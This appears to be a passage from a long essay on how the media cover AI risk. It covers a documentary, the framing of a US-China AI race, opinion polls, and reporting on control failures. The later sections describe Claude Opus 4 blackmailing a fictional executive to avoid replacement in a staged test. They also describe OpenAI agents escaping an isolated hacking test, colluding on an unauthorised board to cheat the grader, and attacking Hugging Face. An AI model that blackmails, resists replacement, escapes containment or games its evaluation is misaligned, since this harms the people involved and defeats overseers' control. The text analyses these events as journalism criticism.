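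Documentaries convey probabilities even less well. A director can put the 5 per cent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers in a caption, but an audience will remember a person instead. In *The AI Doc*, Harris says that some people he knows who work on AI risk don't expect their children to see high school. This is a second-hand report of the beliefs of a few unnamed people in an unusually worried profession. The reviewer on Ebert's site, however, turned it into something like the view of experts in general, writing that the people who know most about what could go wrong fear for their children's existence within the next decade.

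Film-makers also need images, and they can't film an extinction that hasn't happened. Roher and Tyrell partly used images of weapons and physical destruction, a choice thezvi would not have made. Such images could leave viewers afraid of the wrong thing, because they suit a war or a terrorist attack better than a gradual loss of control, in which offices might look much the same while the people inside them made fewer and fewer decisions.

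Harris made a case for dread in *Democracy Now!*'s interview *The AI Doc* (2026), arguing that the race will change once people fear losing everything together more than they fear losing to each other. On that theory, a calm film would fail because cooperation depends on shared fear. Nonfics' *'The AI Doc' Review* defends the personal approach more mildly, saying that parental anxiety makes the film easy to relate to, though its reviewer remained cynical about whether most people would act. Roher's own experience offers little support for Harris's theory. In the same interview, half a year after the release, he said he was still really scared and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life.

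### How many people watched

*The AI Doc* grossed about $1.3 million in cinemas, or a little over 100,000 admissions at roughly $12 a ticket. *The Day After*, which Harris holds up as a model, drew about a thousand times as many people in a single night.

*We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* has passed 10 million views, and another AI in Context film, about the "MechaHitler" episode involving Musk's chatbot Grok, has passed 3 million. These numbers are not directly comparable with cinema tickets, because someone who buys a ticket usually stays to the end, while someone who clicks on a video may leave after a minute. Even so, complete viewings of the first film probably outnumber the cinema tickets. If only one view in ten was completed, the film would still have had about a million complete viewings, roughly nine times the number of tickets.

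The box-office figure doesn't count viewers on Prime Video, where a film can find most of its audience. Tom's Guide's *I cover AI for a living* recommends *The AI Doc* to streaming viewers, and its reviewer, a specialist, came away feeling mainly uncertain. The figure also omits people who never watched the film but heard Roher or Harris talk about it. Their *Democracy Now!* interview took place on 8 October 2026, when the March film had become topical again after a summer of AI-driven hacks and a month of warnings from inside the companies.

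## How competition among developers is reported

People who build AI while warning that it could kill everyone often explain why they continue by saying that they are in a race, and that someone less careful would win if they stopped. *The AI Doc* covers the race just before its interviews with the chief executives, and news reports often repeat the explanation. But "someone" can mean another company in California or the government of China, and a reader who confuses the two will misjudge who could end the race.

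### Two races with one name

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete for customers, investors and researchers. A company that spends three extra months on testing may lose business to one that doesn't. When reporters cover this competition, the blame falls on executives who put speed first and on governments that let them. The obvious remedy is a rule that binds every company, because then being careful puts no company at a disadvantage.

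When reporters describe a contest between the United States and China, they present the same companies as a national team. In these stories, the threat is foreign, and regulators who might slow the companies down are the most likely to be blamed. The proposed remedies are faster development, more public money, or keeping advanced chips out of China. A safety law that would ease competition among the companies can look like giving up the race with China.

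A story can confuse the race between companies with the race between countries when a source uses "we" for both. Suppose an executive tells a reporter, "We can't slow down on our own." The reporter asks whether Congress should slow everyone down, and the executive answers, "Then we'd lose to China." The first "we" is the company, and the second is the country. If the reporter prints both answers without following up, readers may not notice that a law would have solved the first problem, that the company can't slow down alone. They also won't learn how close China is, or whether it might accept a limit too.

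Similarly, in September 2026, within days of Dario Amodei's call for slower development, President Trump was instead describing AI as a contest between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Amodei himself had described it the same way in 2023, when he told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts.

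Reporters also mention the race between countries as background. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that Trump had at first adopted "a light regulatory touch in a race to beat China on AI". This wording presents the administration's own reason for its policy as fact, whereas "in what he called a race" would have attributed the idea to Trump.

Headlines about the contest often focus on who is winning. The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?* quotes commentators who think China is running a different race, with more interest in factories and consumer products than in machines that surpass people. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* compares the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, which makes the release sound like the arrival of a weapon.

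The most detailed count of such language ends in 2020. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 7.9 million American news items, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. A competition frame appeared 1,702 times, more often than frames about killer robots, mass unemployment or an economic gold rush, but it appeared in only 1.3 per cent of AI articles in 2020.

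That figure is surely too low, because the search looked for terms such as "arms race", "battle" and "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It would have missed a sentence such as "Google fears that Microsoft will overtake it in artificial intelligence". The count also combines the two races. These articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation, so many of them were probably about business. About 30 per cent of the uses came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, so companies wrote much of this material themselves.

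*Mainframes*, an earlier CSET study, sorted uses of the competition frame in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* by purpose. Most described the state of the world. The Americans who used the frame to argue for policy change came mainly from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. By the first half of 2026, the arms race was one of the four leading storylines in CARMA's count of AI coverage.

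### How the China story spread in Washington

The idea of a national race took hold in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin said that the nation that led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepted that an arms race was coming but criticised the mainstream media for expecting only two countries to compete. It argued that many countries would compete to develop AI because it is general-purpose software. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) added that talk of an arms race was itself creating new risks.

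American companies soon used the story to seek looser rules and more government spending, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the method: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2018, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting work such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the military, cited China when they pressed for more Pentagon spending on it. A website opposing California's Senate Bill 1047, paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright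 rules.

Policymakers and companies have cited the race with China to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips so that China could not reach human-level AI first, and Anthropic supported such controls. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks, who was then Trump's AI adviser, likewise preferred that Chinese systems run on American chips. Both sides want to beat China but mean different things by it. A reporter who writes that a policy will help America "win" should therefore explain what winning means.

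Much of the talk of an AI race reached the public through paid advertising. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS compared AI to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "America Must Win the AI War". A group funded by Meta bought advertisements on Facebook and television. News audiences saw these advertisements alongside journalists' work, and some of the people behind them then appeared in the news as experts.

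Politicians also picked up the language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked American values to AI development without constraints, and that several senators then adopted the link. This suggests that the idea spread from companies to lawmakers but doesn't prove it, because the senators had been hearing about China from generals and newspapers for years.

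Transformer discloses its own interests in the subject. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and the research institute RAND, two of the organisations the article names as influences on Biden's policy. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, co-authored the research behind the article. So did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has criticised the race story since it began.

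### Whether China is racing

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) is Ó hÉigeartaigh's sharpest attack on the story that the two countries are racing for global dominance. It argues that the story began as a fiction and largely remains one, because a race needs more than one participant and the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mostly among American companies. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote the paper at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

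There is decent evidence that China's government is not racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu, a Chinese company that does want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

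Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that they did not think a race to AGI was under way. A year later, in a paper with Rendall that relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, they wrote that it was far from clear that there was one. A reporter who quoted all of these scholars would therefore not be quoting independent opinions.

The reply is that the rivalry is real, even if the race has no finish line, and that leaving it out would mislead readers. Chinese leaders use competitive language too. Abiri, who rejects the case for racing, quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 order to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and a prominent Chinese computer scientist who called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. By one measure Abiri cites, the performance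 gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months.

Public documents are also weak evidence of what a secretive government intends. Abiri notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's aims from official messages and rule changes because its internal debates are closed. And a country could reach AGI without an official plan if its companies built it first.

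Reporters can resolve much of the dispute by saying what the two countries are competing for. China clearly competes with the United States over chips, exports, military uses and influence. People argue against slowing down by claiming that China is also trying to build superhuman AI first, but this is uncertain. Journalists are wrong to treat evidence of ordinary commercial rivalry as proof of a race to superintelligence, or to conclude from the absence of such a race that China is not a competitor.

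Even some of the fiercest critics accept part of the reply. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) think that an American lead is worth having but can't be kept for long. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. If knowledge spreads this fast, American developers who speed up mostly speed up their competitors too.

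AI that improves itself might be an exception. If a system could do most of the research needed to build its successor, a small lead might grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, because limits on electricity and hardware, along with diminishing returns, would slow the improvement. But the question is open, and the case for racing depends heavily on the answer.

Where readers live also affects the coverage they see. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared 3,055 articles from *The Washington Post* and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. The American paper appeared more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence.

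A reporter can present the race between the United States and China as a danger in itself rather than a contest to be won. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* opens in Paris, where former officials and researchers are playing out a crisis. The players representing the United States block all chip exports to China, and the moderator tells them this has raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan.

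### How a belief in a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announced ambitions and companies' competition for a small number of researchers. But they thought talk of a race could itself encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely.

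A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to pause the most dangerous AI development or continue it. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the United States.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 2 | 1 |

The best result for the United States is that both countries pause, which is worth 3, and the worst is that it pauses alone, which is worth 0. Racing is worth 2 if China pauses and 1 if China races. If the United States believes China will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is therefore better only if p is above one half.

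If the American government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China will pause, it should pause too, because the expected value of pausing is 1.8 and that of racing is 1.6. If a year of stories about an unstoppable China lowers its estimate to 40 per cent, it should race, because pausing is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, even though nothing has changed in Beijing. Chinese officials who see the Americans speed up then have good reason to think Washington is less likely to pause, so they speed up too, and each side ends up doing what the other feared.

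Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning one that becomes true because people act on it. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about China, which may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if the story becomes widely accepted.

The argument fails if one number changes. If racing while China pauses is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p from pausing. The United States should then race whatever it expects China to do, and headlines make no difference. This is roughly the view that Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first to build superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else with little loss to itself. It assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Someone who expects the system to escape would rate winning alone far lower, perhaps below zero, so the appeal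 of racing depends on how controllable people think superintelligence is. Amadori and colleagues are not neutral on this, since two of the four, Alfour and Miotti, are from ControlAI, but the distinction between winning the race and controlling the result is useful whichever side is right.

Some officials already treat loss of control as an acceptable risk of moving fast. Arbel and Tokson quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A reporter who presents such a statement only as a remark about China leaves out the judgement that unreliable systems are safer than being second. Few of the people who would bear the risk have heard the evidence for that judgement.

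There is less evidence that media coverage has set off this spiral. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told the gathering that this made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. The argument predicts this effect, but the example is a single anecdote about a government document, not a news story. Governments also have sources other than the media. According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

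The argument also applies to companies, since an executive who expects competitors to carry on has little reason to stop. A national government can make all its companies slow down together, but nobody can make both the United States and China slow down, so the two governments would need an agreement that each could check. Reporters can look for evidence that China might accept limits or that monitoring could work, which bears directly on p. A story about who is ahead this month doesn't help readers estimate p. False reassurance can be just as harmful, because a country that pauses alone ends up with the worst result in the table.

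### An experiment on the arms race

Whether such stories change what the public wants is a question for a survey experiment. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one on Americans and published it in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how it worked. Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group read nothing else. The others each read one of three short news articles:

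- A nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- An article on the risks said that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people rather than to destroy civilisation.

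All participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint work between research laboratories and common safety standards.

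Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with the statement on military investment by 27 per cent. The nationalist article did not noticeably raise support for investment, and Hawking's appeal did not noticeably change either answer.

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for cooperation barely predicted whether a person also wanted more military AI. People who had read Musk's warning were more likely to see cooperation and more military AI as a choice between the two. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who want to communicate the dangers of an arms race need to explain this trade-off.

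That is good advice, but the experiment supports it only modestly. The Musk and Hawking articles made the same claim about war, and only one of them had an effect. The difference could be due to the speaker, Hawking's gentler message, or chance. With three articles and two statements, the experiment had six chances to find an effect. If these were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent.

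The control group is a bigger limitation for studying the race frame, because its members had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The nationalist article may have failed to change opinions because the introduction had already changed them, or because such messages don't change many minds. Finding out which would require comparing people who read about AI development as a race with people who read the same facts without that word. No one appears to have published such a test since.

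### Polls on leading in AI

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a self-funded poll of 2,000 people in spring 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher, and 37 per cent rated it at 10. RAND called this "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win.

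Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used a rating scale of words instead of numbers. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too important or not important at all. A headline writer could truthfully report that 43 per cent of Americans think it important to lead, or that 77 per cent do. Because the scales differ, the drop from RAND's 72 per cent to Pew's 43 isn't evidence that people lost interest.

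Views on the importance of American leadership in AI differ widely by party and age. Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered it extremely or very important, as did 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over and 26 per cent of those under 30. In RAND's poll, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND took this to mean that many people want the benefits of the technology, and that worries about China come from wider attitudes to the country.

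Neither question covered what people would give up to lead. Change Research, a polling company, asked about this in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might hand the lead to China. Swartz, the company's head of product, names no outside client and gives no exact percentages. In the company's March 2025 survey, a majority chose stricter rules at home over the competitiveness of American companies, but most respondents also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down, so campaigners on either side could quote the survey accurately.

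*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Rachyl Jones, Semafor, 2026) describes a survey that found more support for guardrails and for protecting copyright than for the view that America must lead China in technology. This doesn't show that people would choose guardrails over leading China, since a person can support both. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members would gain from stronger copyright, commissioned the poll. Readers need to know about that interest, though it doesn't make the result wrong, and Change Research's result points the same way.

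Jones saw a disconnect between voters and the people in power, who treat competition with China as a main driver of AI policy. If so, presenting AI development as a race has persuaded politicians more than the public. It has not made the public optimistic about the contest, either. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which only 5 per cent expected AI to improve relations between the United States and China.

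The trade-off questions also have a weakness, because they concern giving up a lead that many people don't think the country has. The strongest models are American, but in Pew's survey only 12 per cent thought that the United States was more advanced in AI, while 36 per cent thought that China was and 33 per cent weren't sure. Someone who believes that China is already ahead may think that stricter rules would give up very little.

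The questions also rest on the race frame's central assumption that rules would bind only one side. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which respondents in seven countries, including China, judged possible AI regulations with varying features. They could choose rules that a rival would also have to follow. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The experiment didn't test whether talk of a race would have changed their minds.

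## How failures of control are reported

Whether it makes sense to race to build AI depends partly on whether developers can control it, and the public learns about that mainly from news of tests and accidents. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a staged test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most reports got the basic events right but were less reliable about the conditions behind the behaviour and what the systems were trying to achieve.

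### The blackmail test, from report to film

Anthropic first described the test in May 2025, in the technical document released with Claude Opus 4, and gave the details a month later in *Agentic misalignment*. The researchers invented a company called Summit Bridge and had a model monitor its email. In the best-known version, they also told the model to serve American interests. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and would replace the model that afternoon with one that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 usually responded by threatening to expose the affair.

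The researchers had made honest alternatives look hopeless. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They then ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers, with very uneven results:

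| Model | Blackmail rate: threat of replacement and conflicting goals | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | about 0% | 0% |

When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, but left the threat and the conflict in place, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

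Few of these conditions appeared in the headlines. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) covered the first version of the test for Fortune. Someone who read only the headline could have concluded that the model had threatened a real Anthropic employee, because the word "fictional" appears only in the summary underneath.

By June, the story was about all models instead of one. In *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, Harvey (2025) wrote on the technology site eWeek that every major model Anthropic tested "did the same thing". Llama 4 Maverick didn't resort to blackmail until the researchers added to its prompt, and GPT-4o rarely did. Anthropic had written only that models from all developers misbehaved "in at least some cases", and it counted leaking documents as misbehavior as well as blackmail. The word "will" in the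 headline is the more serious error because it turns what some models did in one fictional office into a rule about how all models behave. The phrase "if need be" does at least hint that the models faced a forced choice.

The headline of Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* adds that the chatbot will "let you die". This refers to a more extreme version of the test, in which the executive was dying in a server room and the model could cancel the call for help. Most models did so in at least some runs. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived", and it is presumably why Drew Spartz could put "murder" in a video title. But the models learned of their replacement by reading a company's email, and nobody threatened them. They could also cancel emergency calls, which a reader's chatbot can't do.

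Other reporters explained the test conditions and still wrote dramatic stories. A month after Nolan's story, Fortune (2025) called the test a "highly engineered experiment" and quoted the researchers' admission that they had forced models to choose between failure and harm. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* included the forced choice in its headline.

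*The AI Doc* reports only one of the experiment's conditions. In the passage transcribed in Chatfield (2026), *Apocaloptimism & Why We Should Probably Stop Letting Billionaires Grade Their Own Homework*, the speaker says that Anthropic made "a simulated environment", then says of the model that "on its own, it used that information to blackmail the engineer". This is true in the sense that nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but, as Weiss-Blatt complained, it is misleading if viewers take it to mean that nobody had steered the model towards blackmail. Chatfield, a cartoonist who admired the film, came away believing that "Nobody taught the machine to do that".

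The story changed again when people retold the film. Silverstein (2026), in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, wrote for the Sundance festival's website that an AI had learned to blackmail "a CEO because it feared it would be replaced". This version omits the simulation, changes the engineer to a chief executive and attributes fear to the model.

Journalists are only partly to blame for language that attributes intent to AI models. Anthropic itself wrote that models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions". Later in the same text, its researchers were more careful, saying it was unclear how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

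### Whether an engineered result counts

Critics think the blackmail reported in AI safety tests resulted from how researchers set up the tests. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs in the original test, but only in an elaborate situation that researchers had designed to elicit it. They had also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes a related concession by Anthropic about "Chekhov's gun", the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off later. A model that finds an affair and a deadline in the same small set of emails may resort to blackmail because stories usually go that way.

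The usual defence is that such a test isn't meant to measure how often a behaviour occurs. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the point is to find out whether the behaviour exists at all, and which situations bring it out. Similarly, engineers drive a car into a wall to learn what happens in a crash, not to estimate how often drivers hit walls. The article also suggests measuring how long skilled people need to produce the bad behaviour. A model that resorts to blackmail after five minutes of effort is more worrying than one that needs a month.

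In the control runs, where nothing threatened the models, none of them used the affair. This is also evidence against part of the criticism, since some models should have used it if they were merely using every juicy detail they found. It doesn't fully rule out the Chekhov's gun objection, because without the threat the emails contained much less of a plot.

The models might also have behaved badly because they recognised a test and played along. To check this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. In 500 runs, it stated 107 times that the situation was real, and attempted blackmail in 59 of those runs (55.1 per cent). It stated 324 times that it was in a test, and attempted blackmail in 21 of those runs (6.5 per cent). If the model had been playing along, it should have attempted blackmail more often when it said it was in a test. But the researchers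 didn't assign these beliefs at random, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour, so Anthropic drew no firm conclusion.

Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic later connected the blackmail to internet stories about evil AI. On that account, people had unintentionally taught the model to behave this way. A threat that a model copies from fiction can still ruin someone's marriage. The test therefore supports a headline that AI "can" blackmail people. In 2025, safety training didn't reliably stop leading models from doing serious harm when they had a motive and no good alternative.

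### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. IT Pro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reported, from the company's first statement, that OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. OpenAI intended to keep the models in an isolated environment, but some agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events when Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) appeared on 21 July, but it had not known whose model was behind them.

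Five weeks later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat in the test. About 700 joined the attack, which grew out of the cheating.

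Early reports understated the scale of the Hugging Face attack. IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* repeated a claim from Reuters' unnamed sources that one agent had "left notes" for later versions. Before the investigation, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, had assumed that such stories were garbled and that only a few agents had broken out. The investigators then found more than 70,000 messages and files.

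Later reports sometimes erred in the other direction. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported thousands of agents on the board, well above the investigators' count of 1,200. The true total may be higher than 1,200, because the investigators examined only one week in July and OpenAI has said that agents were using such boards from May.

### What was unknown, and who had checked

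In July, nearly everything the public knew about the hack came from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) said in its first sentence that OpenAI was still investigating, and noted that the extent to which agents act on their own is debated. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on a security company's blog, was unusually careful. It listed separately what nobody had established, including whether the agent had human-like intent. It also reported that Reuters couldn't connect the notes to the agent that attacked Hugging Face, a caveat that IT Pro's story had played down.

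OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The investigators didn't assess how good the safeguards were or how far the intrusion went, and they didn't confirm OpenAI's own report. Underhill (2026) states in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that the model behind most of the activity was never meant for the public. This is probably true, but Underhill relies on OpenAI's report for it.

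Readers also disagreed about how independent the investigators could be. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 agent transcripts that the company supplied. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* thought the method "would fail catastrophically" against a more serious threat. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate, for six days in all. METR took no payment from OpenAI, which makes its report much better evidence than a company statement, though weaker than the findings of an inquiry that could demand documents.

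By September, broadcasters had this report to draw on, but they differed over whether to present the companies or the technology as the problem. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, covered the incident for NPR as a sign that the industry was moving faster than its own safety measures. The BBC focused on the technology, with the headline "AI is becoming harder to control – can humans stay in charge?" appearing alongside *AI agents went on an uncontrolled hacking spree*.

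On PBS, Gary Marcus blamed OpenAI more directly. In *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (Brangham and Norris), he read out a message in which an agent called its own attack "arguably unauthorized", and he asked why no monitoring system had caught it. He accepted that the agents were powerful but thought OpenAI's weak oversight deserved as much attention. *AI models' loss of human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment* similarly reported the argument that the outcome shouldn't have surprised anyone, since some safeguards had been switched off.

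### What the agents were after

The BBC reported the agents' emotions well but their aims less well. *La IA es cada vez más difícil de dominar* (2026), BBC News Mundo's Spanish version of the report, quotes agents' excited messages and explains that the agents were imitating the human hackers and programmers whose work they had trained on. It refers cautiously to "apparent objectives", but it also states that the agents coordinated attacks in an effort to hide their actions from humans.

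The investigators, however, found that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", as Greenblatt writes. Most were trying to fool the program that marked the test, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how that program worked. Some of their methods would also have misled a person who read the records, so the BBC was partly right about the effect. The aim still matters because an agent that sets out to deceive its overseers is much closer to the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe than one that cheats a marking program as a bad way of doing its task.

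According to Cotra, some agents volunteered to end their own runs early so that the others could learn how the marking worked. This behaviour looks more like teamwork than the self-preservation that retellings of the blackmail test suggest, although ending a run isn't the same as being permanently replaced.

It can be reasonable to say that an agent "wants" something. A chess player who thinks "the program wants my queen" can predict its moves without supposing that it has feelings. The Hugging Face agents tried one route after another to the same result, which is good evidence of a goal in this limited sense. "Feared" is a stronger claim because it describes an experience, and the messages and the attack provide little evidence of that.

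Neither the BBC nor PBS made the claim about human-level awareness that Bode accused the press of making. Bode's complaint applies more to the verbs their reporters used than to what they claimed. William Brangham, the PBS interviewer, used the term "rogue agents" but conceded that it wasn't necessarily appropriate.

### "Rogue", "escaped" and "refused"

Most of the agents were using forbidden means to pursue the test score that OpenAI had set them. Calling them "rogue" suggests instead that they had turned on OpenAI, like someone once loyal who now acts against an employer or a country. A commenter on Cotra's post likewise suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. "Rogue" also puts the blame on the agent, as in "rogue employee", and readers may then forget to ask who reduced the safeguards. Cotra uses the word more narrowly, defining a "rogue deployment"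 as a set of agents running inside a company without its permission, whatever their motives.

Security engineers say a program has "escaped" when it reaches beyond the environment meant to contain it, which doesn't imply intent. This meaning fits the incident, since the agents did get out. But the word also suggests a desire to get out, and *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) makes that meaning hard to avoid by using "escaped" together with "conspired".

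"Refused" has two nearly opposite meanings. Harvey wrote that models under threat "don't just refuse orders", treating refusal as a minor form of rebellion. But developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI had reduced refusals for its hacking test. Refusal sounds like a loss of control in a story about shutdown, but more refusals might have helped before the Hugging Face attack.

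Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, thinks describing AI in human terms does real damage because it shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns the company admiration. Marcus was more forgiving, saying on PBS that everyday vocabulary offers few alternatives.

An experiment gives some support to Marcus's relaxed view. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 815 Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. Some read neutral articles that described language models or recommendation systems in human-like terms, and others read the same articles in plainer terms. For instance, the plainer version replaced "how they think and make the decisions they do" with "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on whether readers expected people to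 lose control of AI. It also made no noticeable difference to how they divided the blame for harm among the user, the developer and the AI system, which Dooms fears it could change.

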